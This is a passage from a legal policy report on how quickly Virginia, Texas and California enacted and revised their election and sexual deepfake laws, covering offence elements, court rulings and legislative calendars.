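# How quickly US states revised their deepfake laws, and what the record shows about AI lawmaking

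## What a deepfake law contains and how a state revises one

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with software so that it realistically shows something that did not happen. The word combines "deep learning", the kind of AI behind the technique, and "fake". *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms* (Mohlin, 2025) traces it to a Reddit user who put celebrities' faces onto the bodies in existing pornographic videos in 2017. State legislators in the United States introduced their first deepfake bills in 2019. Michigan became the 48th state with a deepfake law in August 2025, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*. Among AI harms, deepfakes are a narrow problem, and the first states to act have had seven years to revise their laws. This report examines how often they did so and why.

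Older laws left a gap in New York, which had no law against manipulated sexual images of adults. Between 2019 and 2021 Patrick Carey, then about 20, took former schoolmates' photographs from their social media accounts, put their faces into pornographic videos and posted the results with the women's names, addresses and phone numbers. According to Mohlin, prosecutors could charge him under the laws on child sexual abuse material only because they found one image of an underage girl.

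Most of the laws that states wrote to close such gaps cover either intimate images or elections. *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation* (Wangen, 2024), which a legal intern on the Wyoming legislature's staff wrote for a committee, lists the two settings as campaign materials and explicit content shared without consent. An intimate image law forbids making or sharing sexual or nude images of a person without that person's consent. An election deepfake law bans deceptive deepfakes about candidates or elections, or requires a label on them. Laws on child sexual abuse imagery are older than both, and many states have extended them to cover AI images.

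### The parts of an offence

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, offers legislators a template called the *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, which is short enough to examine part by part.

The law starts by defining "synthetic media" as an image, audio or video recording of a person's appearance, speech or conduct that someone has created or manipulated with "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology" to produce something realistic but false. A generative adversarial network is a pair of AI models, one trained to make fakes and the other to detect them. The fake must also be one that a reasonable person would think shows a real individual doing or saying something that never occurred, or one that would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression than the original.

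Naming a technique in this way is risky because courts tend to read a general phrase in light of the specific words beside it. Mohlin argues that a court could therefore limit "other digital technology", a phrase Delaware's law also uses, to close relatives of the named method. That would probably still cover diffusion models, now the leading way to generate images, but might not cover a fake made by hand in Photoshop. Other states define the material by what the finished image shows or by how real it looks.

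The model law prohibits only distribution, and only within 90 days of an election in which the candidate is on the ballot (the election window). Making a deepfake without distributing it does not violate the law, nor does posting one in the spring before a November election. The law applies to any "person, corporation, committee or other entity", including a voter who forwards a clip and the campaign that commissioned it.

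The intent element, the state of mind required for liability, appears in two places. The definition covers only media that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure its reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. The prohibition then applies to anyone who "knows or should have known" that the media is of that kind. On a natural reading, the first intent belongs to whoever made the clip, so a person who merely shares it could be liable for carelessness. Moving a few words from one clause to the other would change who is at risk without changing the bill's title.

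Under the disclaimer exception, a deepfake is lawful if it carries a prescribed label stating that artificial intelligence has manipulated or generated it. The law also exempts satire and parody, news programmes and publications that make clear the material is doubtful or false, and broadcasters that air a paid advertisement after a good-faith check.

The candidate may ask a court to stop publication, and the state's election agency may seek a fine of up to $1,000. The maximum fine is $5,000 for a violator who intends to cause violence or bodily harm, and $10,000 for a repeat violation within five years. Several states went further and made the offence a crime. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compared eighteen election laws and found penalties ranging from modest civil fines to five years in prison.

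Laws on intimate images are structured differently. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group, drafted a *Model State Law* that prohibits knowingly disclosing an image of an identifiable person's naked intimate parts, or of that person taking part in a sexual act, while knowing or recklessly disregarding that the person did not consent. It makes exceptions for voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings and for disclosures in the public interest, but has no window and no disclaimer exception. The model law was written with genuine photographs in mind. In a face-swapped video the exposed body belongs to someone else, so a defendant could argue that the text does not cover it. *Drafting an Effective “Revenge Porn” Law* (Franks, 2021) reports that 48 state legislatures had passed criminal laws on sharing intimate images by October 2021. Many of them first addressed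 sexual deepfakes by amending an existing statute.

States disagree about whether a label should also matter for sexual deepfakes. Louisiana excludes a sexual deepfake from its offence if a clear disclosure stays on screen throughout, while Florida rules out that defence. Mohlin sides with Florida, arguing that the injury comes from the use of the image against its subject, however convincing the fake is. That seems right for sexual images, because a voter who reads the label on a fake speech is no longer deceived, but a label on a sexual deepfake does not restore the woman's privacy.

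### Four states of mind

American lawyers usually rank states of mind by the four levels in the *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Suppose that four people each post the same fake nude picture of a colleague, and that the law depends on the harm she suffers.

| State of mind | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | He posts it to humiliate her |
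| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | He posts it for money on a site her co-workers read, and knows what will follow |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm | He sees that people may recognise her, and posts it anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | It never occurs to him that anyone could recognise her |

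Proof of a higher mental state satisfies a law that requires only a lower one, so lowering the required state widens the offence. The *Model Penal Code* also has two default rules that give drafting slips serious consequences. If a law names no mental state for an element, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. If it names one without saying which element it belongs to, that state applies to every element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviewed the case law in twenty-five states whose provisions reflect the Code's influence and found that the second rule has caused specific problems in the courts.

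Many intimate image laws at first required an intent to harm. Utah's 2014 law covered only people who acted "with the intent to cause emotional distress or harm". Franks, who advised on many of these statutes as president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, objects that such clauses treat motive as if it were state of mind. They exclude people who share the images to make money, entertain friends or win attention. She cites her organisation's 2017 survey of 3,044 adult social media users, in which nearly 80% of those who admitted sharing such images gave some reason other than a wish to hurt the person. The figure deserves some caution, because only about 150 respondents (one in twenty) admitted to it and they had an obvious reason to deny malice. Even a much lower share would still leave a large gap in the law.

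Legislators who keep the purpose requirement often do so because they think it protects the law from a free speech challenge. Franks answers that the Supreme Court has never required one, and that courts in New York and North Carolina struck down cyberbullying laws that included one, finding words like "harass" and "torment" too vague. By 2021 every state supreme court that had ruled on an intimate image law had upheld it, including Illinois's, which has no purpose requirement. Those cases were about privacy, however, so they offer less support for election laws, which regulate political speech.

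### When a legislature can act

A state can revise a law only when its legislature is in session. Forty-six legislatures hold a regular session every year, while those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years. *Why 46 States Meet Annually* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts only nineteen states with annual sessions in 1960. Annual sessions can be brief. New Mexico's 2026 regular session lasted from January 20 to February 19 (National Conference of State Legislatures [NCSL], 2026). Only nine states have full-time legislators, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*.

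Legislatures can meet in special sessions between regular ones, but a governor or legislature calls these for a particular subject. North Dakota's in 2026 were about rural health funding and the herbal drug kratom. So a Texas legislator who spotted a flaw in a deepfake law in the autumn of 2019 would ordinarily have waited until January 2021 to fix it. Two years is therefore the shortest usual gap between versions in Texas, while legislators in New York and California, who meet every year, could have acted a year sooner.

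A law's enactment and effective dates can also differ. A bill becomes law when the governor signs it or when it passes by another constitutional route, and it takes effect on the date that the bill or a default rule sets. According to MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates*, laws take effect on enactment in Delaware and Hawaii, generally 90 days after the session ends in Texas, and on the following January 1 in California. Legislators can often shorten the wait with an emergency clause, which in South Dakota requires a two-thirds vote of the members of each house. Effective dates can therefore make legislators look slower than they were. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a list of state statutes, gives January 1, 2025 for two California acts that the governor had signed the previous September. Enactment is the better date for measuring how fast legislators respond, because it marks their decision.

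A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so legislators must review the law or let it lapse. New Hampshire's rules on legislation let the state's legislature repeal a law in the same bill that enacts it, with the repeal taking effect later. Massachusetts enacted an election deepfake law in November 2024 that expired in February 2025.

### What counts as a revision

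From here on, "revision" means an enacted change to the text of an existing deepfake law, or a new law that replaces or visibly repairs it. The revision interval is the time from a law's enactment or last revision to its next revision.

When a state first adds deepfakes to an old law on genuine intimate photographs, as Hawaii did in 2021, that counts as enacting its deepfake law, and the time to revision is measured from then. Idaho's changes to its law on explicit synthetic media, in force since July 2026, count as a revision because the law already covered deepfakes. Changes that only update cross-references, such as Utah's in 2025, do not count as revisions. The expiry of a law under its own sunset clause does not count either, because legislators did not vote on anything new. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-288* (2025) both created a new right to sue over intimate digital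 depictions and amended the existing criminal provisions, so each part has to be counted under the law it changes.

Court rulings have a separate column because a law stays in the statute book when a judge blocks it. The legislature may then fix its wording, appeal or do nothing.

A count of revisions is only a starting point, because the reason for each change matters as much as its date. Legislators may amend a law after one year because they watch the technology closely, or because they wrote the first version badly. A law unchanged since 2019 may work well, or nobody may have used it.

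### The limits that courts enforce

The First Amendment limits government regulation of private speech but does not bar it entirely. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns against speech restrictions, argues that existing deepfake laws are "highly unlikely" to pass this test. Federal courts have since blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii.

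Much of the dispute is about whether a ban is necessary when rebuttal might be enough. In 2019 the sponsor of a California bill illustrated the need for it with a slowed-down video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed drunk. The state's newspaper publishers replied that the press had exposed the trick within days. Carver (2024), in *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, examined the four state election laws that existed in late 2023 and concluded that none made proper use of counterspeech, the idea that true speech is the remedy for false speech. The argument for counterspeech is strong when a clip surfaces months before the vote, but much weaker when it surfaces the night before. It has little relevance to sexual images, because few of the victims' troubles come from people believing something false.

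Three other objections recur. A law is overbroad if it catches a substantial amount of protected speech along with its proper target, as a ban on election deepfakes might catch parody. It is vague if people cannot tell what it forbids. FindLaw's *Overbreadth and Vagueness* describes the danger as a chilling effect, in which speakers keep quiet to be safe. The third objection, compelled speech, applies to labels, because a disclaimer rule makes a speaker carry the state's words. A label that covers the screen can also spoil the joke in a parody.

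A challenger can attack a law as applied, to protect one speaker in one use, or on its face, to stop the law in all or most of its uses. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision about social media laws, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that it has made facial challenges "hard to win". In a free speech case, a facial challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate ones. A satirist with one banned video has a much easier as-applied case, but winning it leaves the law in force against everyone else.

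People who challenge a law usually seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. A preliminary injunction holds while the case proceeds, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against an election law in October 2024 and a permanent one against the same law in August 2025. Deepfake laws also use the term for the order a candidate can obtain against a fake.

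Section 230, a federal provision from 1996, also protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. It overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. In August 2025 the same California judge held that Section 230 preempted a state law requiring large platforms to block election deepfakes, as applied to X and the video site Rumble, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. Section 230 protects a service only as an intermediary for other people's content, and Franks points out that a service that helps create the content can be prosecuted under state criminal law. There is some case that an app that turns a user's photograph of a classmate into a nude is only a tool, but a stronger case that it is a co-author. A state that wants to reach such an app therefore has good reason to forbid making the image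 as well as hosting it.

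## Virginia and Texas: two of the first laws, 2019 to 2026

Virginia and Texas both passed deepfake laws in 2019. Virginia's General Assembly added a sentence to its existing intimate image law. The Texas Legislature created a new election offence and did not address sexual deepfakes of adults until 2023. By December 2026 each state had revised its law on sexual deepfakes once, but Texas had not revised its election law.

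### Virginia's added sentence

Virginia's intimate image law dates from 2014. Justia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2014) reproduces a version that made it a misdemeanour to maliciously disseminate or sell an image of another person who is nude or partly undressed, "with the intent to coerce, harass, or intimidate". The image could be "created by any means whatsoever", which already covered pictures made with software. But it had to depict "another person" undressed, so the law was still open to the usual objection that the body in a face-swap is somebody else's.

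Legislators closed that gap on March 18, 2019, with a bill that redefined the victim and became chapter 490 of that year's acts (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2019). "Another person" now includes anyone whose image was used in "creating, adapting, or modifying" the picture, if the maker meant to depict an actual person and that person is recognisable by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic. The Senate had an identical bill (BillTrack50, 2019), so the statute's history lists two chapters for one change.

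The sentence does not specify a technique or require realism. A crude or labelled fake qualifies if people can recognise the victim. The wording also covers the output of image generators that did not exist in 2019. Its one weakness is the assumption that somebody used the victim's picture. A generator can now produce an image of a well-known actress from her typed name, and a prosecutor would have to argue that the photographs in the model's training data count as her image "used" in making the fake.

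By widening the crime, the 2019 bill probably also widened victims' right to sue. Virginia created that right in 2017, and Pender & Coward's *New Tort Law in Virginia* (2025) explains that it covers people injured by the conduct that the criminal section forbids.

Legislators did not change the intent element, so the law still does not cover people who share a fake for money or to amuse their friends. The law is much stricter on consent, requiring only that the defendant had "reason to know" he lacked authority.

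Virginia first revised its law on April 8, 2024, five years and three weeks later. The revision took effect that July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024). It extended the offence to images that expose no intimate parts but meet Virginia's definition of obscenity, so a fake of a recognisable woman in a sexual act can now qualify without nudity. It also gave prosecutors ten years to bring a case. According to Plural Policy (2024), that period starts when the victim discovers the offence, which matters because deepfakes can circulate for years before the person in them finds out. The House adopted the final version by 69 votes to 30.

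VPAP's *HB2288* (2025) lists a 2025 bill for a tiered system of penalties as killed. On August 29, 2026, the official Code of Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* showed no change after the 2024 revision. Virginia's legislature meets every year, and it revised the law in one of its seven regular sessions after 2019. The 2024 revision did not touch the deepfake sentence, which suggests that legislators saw nothing in it to repair. Keeping the narrow intent element in that revision is a better reason to criticize them than the pace of their revisions.

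### The Texas election law and the bills to widen it

The Texas law began as Senate Bill 751 (SB 751), which took effect on September 1, 2019. It makes it an offence to create a "deep fake video" and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, if the creator means to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". The law defines such a video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that seems to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". The offence is a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail.

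The definition covers only video, so a still image or a cloned voice in an automated phone call falls outside it. The same person must both create the video and cause its publication, so people who forward somebody else's clip commit no offence, and a campaign that buys a finished clip from a consultant can argue that it created nothing. The law has no exception for satire or for videos that carry a disclaimer, so only the requirement of "intent to deceive" can protect them.

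Texas legislators tried to close these gaps. *S.B. No. 1044*, a 2023 bill by Senator Nathan Johnson, would have covered anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake, extended the election window from 30 days to 90, and added a lesser offence for other misleading images. The Senate passed it, but it did not become law. Johnson tried again in 2025 with *S.B. No. 893*, which also failed. At least two House bills that year would have amended the same subsection. H.B. 556 would have replaced "deep fake video" with "artificially generated media", a term that included images, audio and written text, and *H.B. No. 401* would have deleted the 30-day window, but neither became law.

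H.B. 366, the 2025 bill that came closest to becoming law, would have left the 2019 offence unchanged and required a disclosure on political advertising that showed a candidate or officeholder saying or doing something that never happened. The text in the Texas Legislature's records covered images and audio as well as video, and exempted simple changes to brightness or colour. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the bill would have applied to candidates, officeholders and political committees that spent more than $100 on political advertising, and would have let the Texas Ethics Commission decide the size and wording of the label.

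In 2025 the House passed H.B. 366 by 102 votes to 40 over objections from hardline conservatives. Representative Andy Hopper said government should not be "a nanny state police force". Representative Mitch Little argued, according to Texas Scorecard, that the spending threshold could catch grassroots activists whose money had nothing to do with the meme in question. The Senate let the bill die. In 2023 the Senate had passed a bill to tighten the rules, but the House had not.

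The 2019 wording therefore governed the 2026 campaign. The Texas Tribune (2026) called AI in political advertising "a free-for-all" and described a run of ads from the Republican primary for the U.S. Senate. Ken Paxton posted a video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, with a disclaimer at the end. Cornyn posted a much slicker video showing Wesley Hunt as a "show dog", with no disclaimer. Both appeared in January, before the law's window for the March primary opened.

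In September Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a police complaint over ads by the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. She argued that state law bans deceptive video so close to an election, and Patrick's campaign replied that the ads were obvious parodies (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). The news broke on September 21, 43 days before the general election. Under the text of the law, the ads could be criminal only if they were still going out in October, and a prosecutor would still need to prove an intent to deceive. As lieutenant governor, Patrick presides over the Senate, where H.B. 366 had stalled the year before.

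### What *Ex parte Stafford* means for the election law

Twelve days after SB 751 took effect, TribTalk's *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019) predicted that judges would strike it down, because the U.S. Supreme Court had held in 2012 that even a deliberate lie about military honours is protected speech. Five years later, the state's highest criminal court struck down a different subsection of the same section of the code, two above the one SB 751 added.

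John Stafford, a Democratic activist in Plano, sent text messages about nonpartisan local races, and the messages appeared to come from a conservative campaign. Prosecutors charged him under § 255.004(b), the "true source" provision, which forbids misrepresenting the source of a campaign communication. On September 4, 2024, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held the provision unconstitutional on its face, with one judge dissenting.

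Judge McClure (2024), in *Ex parte Stafford*, accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deception, but found the law far too broad for the purpose. He objected to the phrase "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", which also appears in the deepfake subsection as the required intent. He reasoned that political speech is meant to influence elections, so the phrase excludes almost nothing and would cover even a message reminding people to vote. He also objected that the provision caught truthful messages, did not require a falsehood to be material, and made no exception for people who repost. Presiding Judge Keller (2024), concurring, stressed parody and pen names. Hamilton, Madison and Jay would have broken this law by signing the Federalist Papers "Publius".

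The deepfake subsection is easier to defend than the true source provision. It covers only video of events that did not happen, made to deceive, and it does not apply to people who repost the video. Keller suggested that the true source provision might have survived if "represents" had meant something like "assert as fact", and the deepfake subsection's requirement of an intent to deceive is close to that. The state also argued that a reply may come too late in a campaign, and the majority conceded that counterspeech might not be an adequate substitute for the true source provision. That argument is stronger for the deepfake subsection because it applies only in a short period before an election.

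Still, under *Stafford*, one of the law's two intent requirements is no longer a serious limit, so the state's defence of the law depends almost entirely on the other, "created with the intent to deceive". A deceptive clip about something trivial would satisfy the definition, and the 2012 decision protects that kind of lie. The state would find it hardest to defend the prosecution of a parodist.

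The ruling also makes the failed bills look riskier. FIRE argued that the proposals to widen § 255.004 had the same flaws that the lower court had found in the true source provision. The argument is most persuasive against H.B. 401, because the 30-day window is one of the few features that limit the offence to a period when rebuttal is hard. It is weaker against adding audio, because a cloned voice can deceive voters as well as a video can.

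Legislators met four months after the decision but did not fix either subsection. In August 2026 the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* still included the provision the court had struck down, followed by the 2019 deepfake text.

### The sexual deepfake offence of 2023

Texas criminalized sexual deepfakes in 2023 with SB 1361, which reused the definition from the 2019 election law. Under that definition, a "deep fake video" had to be created with intent to deceive. The new offence, § 21.165 of the Penal Code, prohibited knowingly producing or distributing such a video without the depicted person's consent if it showed the person with intimate parts exposed or engaged in sexual conduct.

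Both conditions were poorly suited to fake nudes. The video requirement excluded still photographs, which anyone could fake by 2023. A site that openly advertised its pictures as fakes could also argue that it deceived nobody.

Legislators fixed both problems at the next regular session by passing two bills with the same new definition. Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 449* (2025) did little else, while Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441* added a good deal more. "Deep fake video" became "deep fake media", meaning any "visual depiction" made or altered with software, AI or other technological means. The bills also replaced the intent to deceive with a test of appearance. The result must look to a reasonable person like a real person and be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". Prosecutors should find this easier to prove than the maker's intent, but an obvious cartoon or a clumsy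 composite, which Virginia's wording would cover, may now fall outside the Texas offence even where everyone recognises the victim.

SB 441 went further in several directions:

- A threat to make or distribute such media in order to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate is now an offence.
- Consent counts only if the depicted person signed a written agreement in plain language.
- A label or disclaimer is no defence.
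- The offence is a felony if the victim is under 18 or the offender has a previous conviction under the section.
- An AI developer has a defence if its terms of use prohibit such images and it took technical steps to prevent them.

The bill also created civil liability for owners of nudification apps, for people who recklessly process payments for the images, and for websites that fail to remove an image within 72 hours of a request. The Texas Legislature's official analysis described the aim as "modernizing existing laws". However, a victim who sues someone for making or sharing an image must prove intent to harm, which the criminal offence does not require. The criminal case, which only a prosecutor can bring, may therefore be easier to prove.

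The codified section in Justia's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Media* (2025) lists SB 441 as the only source of its changes, so the two bills amount to one revision, which took effect on September 1, 2025. LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB442* (2025) shows that a third bill on the same section passed the Senate in March but went no further. Separate laws from that session covered sexual images of computer-generated children and AI systems built to produce abuse images.

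### How far *Ex parte Jones* protects it

No part of § 21.165 has the constitutional backing of § 21.16, the older Texas law on genuine intimate images. Prosecutors charged Jordan Jones under § 21.16 with disclosing a nude photograph of a woman and revealing who she was. A lower court held the law invalid in 2018, partly because it could punish someone who passed on a picture without knowing that it was private. Legislators amended the law in response, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the old version in *Ex parte Jones* (2021).

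The court did so by reading a mental-state requirement into the text. Grammatically, the word "intentionally" applied only to the disclosure, not to the earlier words about consent. The court relied instead on a presumption much like the *Model Penal Code*'s default rule. It held that the defendant must have known that consent was missing or recklessly disregarded the risk, and must have knowingly or recklessly identified the victim. Read that way, the law passed strict scrutiny. The court found that sexual privacy was a compelling interest and that victims "cannot counterspeak their way out" of its loss.

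The reasoning about consent in *Jones* should also apply to Section 21.165, which likewise puts the words about consent before "knowingly", and a court could fill the gap in the same way. The privacy argument applies less well. *Jones* relied on the victim's reasonable expectation that a particular photograph would stay private, and described the law as aimed at people who had been in intimate relationships and then circulated the images in revenge. A deepfake often starts from a public photograph, and its maker may never have met the victim. The 2023 offence also covers production without distribution and requires no proof of harm.

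When legislators removed the requirement of intent to deceive and ruled out labels as a defence, they also gave up any argument that the law targets fraud. Texas would have to persuade a court that a person's interest in her own sexual image covers realistic fakes. That argument seems sound, since a convincing fake can also cause the humiliation and lost jobs that worried the court in *Jones*, but *Jones* did not decide the question.

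As a Texas Court of Appeals (2023) pointed out, *Jones* also has no value as precedent because the judges marked the opinion "do not publish". Other Texas courts have instead adopted its reasoning as their own.

### What meeting every second year does

| Law | Enacted | Main content | Time to next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, intimate images | March 2019 | Images built from a recognisable person's picture | 5 years |
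| | April 2024 | Obscene images without nudity; ten years to prosecute | None after 2 years 8 months |
| Texas, elections | Mid-2019 | Deceptive video within 30 days of an election | None after 7½ years |
| Texas, sexual deepfakes | Mid-2023 | Deceptive sexual video | 2 years |
| | Mid-2025 | Any realistic visual media; threats, consent and labels | None after 18 months |

Texas has not revised its election law in any of its three regular sessions since 2019, but it revised the sexual offence at its only opportunity. Virginia's legislature meets every year, so it had more opportunities, but it revised its laws no faster. Politics therefore explains the pace of revision better than the calendar does. Votes on H.B. 449 were nearly unanimous, whereas the House split over labelling political advertisements.

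The calendar does slow Texas down after a bill fails. A bill that dies in May has to wait until the January after next, about 20 months later and after a general election. Senate Bill 1044 failed before the 2024 election and H.B. 366 before the 2026 one. The calendar also adds pressure at the end of a session. Negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on a final version of SB 441, and both houses approved it on May 31, 2025, two days before adjournment. If the chambers had not agreed, the rules on apps, threats and payment processors would have waited until 2027, although the narrower H.B. 449 had already passed.

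The timing has one advantage for election law. Regular sessions begin about two months after a general election, when legislators still remember its abuses, and most new laws take effect that September, ahead of the next year's primaries. Legislators can also prepare between sessions. According to MultiState, the House speaker created a select committee on AI in April 2024, and it reported the following month.

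Texas legislators filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9, 2026, the first day of filing for the next session (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). Mary González, who wrote H.B. 401, filed 42 of them (Tammye, 2026, *First day of pre-filing in the Texas House*). The legislature convenes in January 2027. A revision on the usual timetable would take effect that September, so 2028 would be the first general election year it covered.

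## California's laws on sexual deepfakes, 2019 to 2026

California also passed a law on sexual deepfakes in 2019. Assembly Bill 602 (AB 602), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 3, gave the person in the image a right to sue, whereas Virginia had widened an existing crime. In 2024 the legislature created a separate crime and placed a duty on social media platforms. Although it meets every year, it did not amend AB 602 until October 2025, after San Francisco's city attorney had tried to use the law against websites that make fake nudes.

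### The right to sue

Californians could already sue over a genuine intimate photograph if they had reasonably expected it to stay private. That requirement does not fit a deepfake, because the person in it usually does not know the picture exists. AB 602 let people sue over sexual deepfakes by adding § 1708.86 to the Civil Code. Assemblymember Marc Berman, who wrote the bill, described women whose photographs end up "seamlessly grafted into pornographic content" in *California Clamps Down on Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* (2019).

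SAG-AFTRA, the film and television actors' union, sponsored the bill, and the wording reflects its concerns. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019) protects a person who appears, because of digital manipulation, to be "giving a performance they did not actually perform", and covers only portions of an "audiovisual work". This wording fits an actress whose face somebody has put into a pornographic film much better than it fits a schoolgirl in a still picture.

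Someone who both made and disclosed a fake was liable if he knew or reasonably should have known that the person in it had not consented, a standard close to negligence. Someone who disclosed another person's fake was liable only if he actually knew this. Neither had to intend harm, so California avoided the weakness in Virginia's law. A disclaimer was no defence, and consent had to be a signed agreement in plain language.

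A victim who suffered harm could recover her losses or choose statutory damages, which the law sets in advance so that she does not have to prove an amount. Statutory damages ranged from $1,500 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She could also claim the defendant's profits, punitive damages and legal fees.

Constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky advised legislators that an identical bill raised no constitutional concerns because it regulated speech on purely private matters. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 621* (2025), nobody appeared to have challenged the law in more than five years. That is weak evidence that it would survive in court, since few defendants have reason to contest a law that few victims can use.

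### A crime and a reporting route in 2024

Newsom signed two more laws on September 19, 2024, and both took effect on January 1, 2025. Later that month he signed AB 1831, which Assemblymember Marc Berman (2024) wrote to cover AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Senate Bill 926 (SB 926) made it a crime to create and distribute some sexual deepfakes. California's existing offence of sharing intimate images applied only if the people involved had agreed or understood that the image would stay private. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 926* (2024) points out, the victim of a deepfake may not know the image exists. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 926* (2024) drops that condition for fakes that a reasonable person would believe authentic. An adult commits a misdemeanour by intentionally creating and distributing such a fake if they know or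 should know that this will cause serious emotional distress and the person depicted suffers that distress. The maximum penalty for a repeat offence or one against a minor is a year in county jail and a $2,000 fine.

The offence seems not to cover people who only pass on somebody else's fake, because the text joins "creates" and "distributes" with "and". It also exempts anyone who was under 18 at the time. That exemption would cover the five eighth-graders in a case the committee had cited, who were "egregiously involved" in circulating fake images of 16 others at a California school. The committee's July analysis does not mention the exemption, so legislators probably added it when they amended the bill in August. Keeping children out of the criminal courts is a reasonable aim, but the exemption leaves many of the incidents behind the bill to schools and civil lawsuits.

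To defend the bill against a free speech challenge, the committee relied on *People v. Iniguez*, a 2016 decision that upheld an earlier version of the intimate image offence. The *Iniguez* court stressed that the defendant had to intend serious distress and that the parties had understood the pictures to be private. SB 926 requires neither, so the decision only partly supports it. Texas has the same difficulty with *Ex parte Jones*.

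The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 981* (2024) requires social media platforms to give Californian account holders a way to report sexual deepfakes of themselves. A platform must confirm receipt within 48 hours, send an update within seven days, and decide within 30 days of the confirmation whether the report has a reasonable basis. If circumstances beyond its control delay the decision, it has until 60 days after the report. It must block the image from public view while it decides, and remove the image if it finds a reasonable basis for the report.

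Because the block comes before the decision, a slow decision hurts the person who posted the image more than the person in it. However, the law sets no deadline for the block itself, and it includes no penalty. It also excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Legislators passed it without a dissenting vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB981* (2024), and Snap and the industry group TechNet supported it. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 981* records one notable opponent, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that thought the bill violated the First Amendment and Section 230. Congress has since added a federal duty to remove such images.

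### San Francisco sues the websites

On August 15, 2024, five weeks before Newsom signed those laws, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 nudification sites, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The sites drew more than 200 million visits in six months, according to San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the case began with an article about teenage victims that two of his litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, had sent him one weekend.

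Only the people depicted could sue under AB 602, so Chiu used California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets certain public prosecutors sue over any unlawful business practice. He listed § 1708.86 among the laws the sites had broken.

Briver LLC, which allegedly ran two of the sites, settled the suit by accepting a permanent injunction and agreeing to pay $100,000. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reported that ten sites were offline or unavailable in California by June 2025. By February 2026, a second defendant had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three others that had not responded to the suit. His office was still trying to serve papers on one more.

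The case also showed weaknesses in the older law. Chiu said victims had found almost no legal recourse, partly because they could rarely tell which website had made an image. Without knowing whom to sue, they had little use for a right to sue. A public prosecutor can investigate, but the Unfair Competition Law allowed a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. Briver's $100,000 equals the maximum penalty for 40 violations.

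The operators were also hard to reach, as the Assembly committee described many of them as fly-by-night entities outside California's jurisdiction. They depend on ordinary companies for payments, hosting and web addresses, but § 1708.86 did not mention those companies. Some domain registrars voluntarily helped Chiu take sites down. He told legislators in a letter, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621* (2025), that the law let "enablers of bad actors" profit with impunity.

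### How AB 621 rewrote the 2019 law

Chiu sponsored the bill that followed, AB 621. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, the Assembly passed it 78 to 0, and Newsom signed it on October 13. Disagreement did not hold up the revision, which came six years and ten days after the original law but only 14 months after Chiu filed his suit. Legislators acted soon after someone with an investigative staff had tried to enforce the law and could tell them where it failed.

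| § 1708.86 | 2019 text | Text after AB 621 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | "any portion of an audiovisual work" | "a visual or audiovisual work", "including an image" |
| Person protected | Someone who appears to be "giving a performance they did not actually perform" | Someone "portrayed in sexually explicit material" |
| Sharing another person's fake | Liable if he "knows" there was no consent | Liable if he "knows, or reasonably should know" |
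| Minors | No separate rule | Liable if the person "was a minor when the material was created" |
| Helpers | Not mentioned | Anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" |
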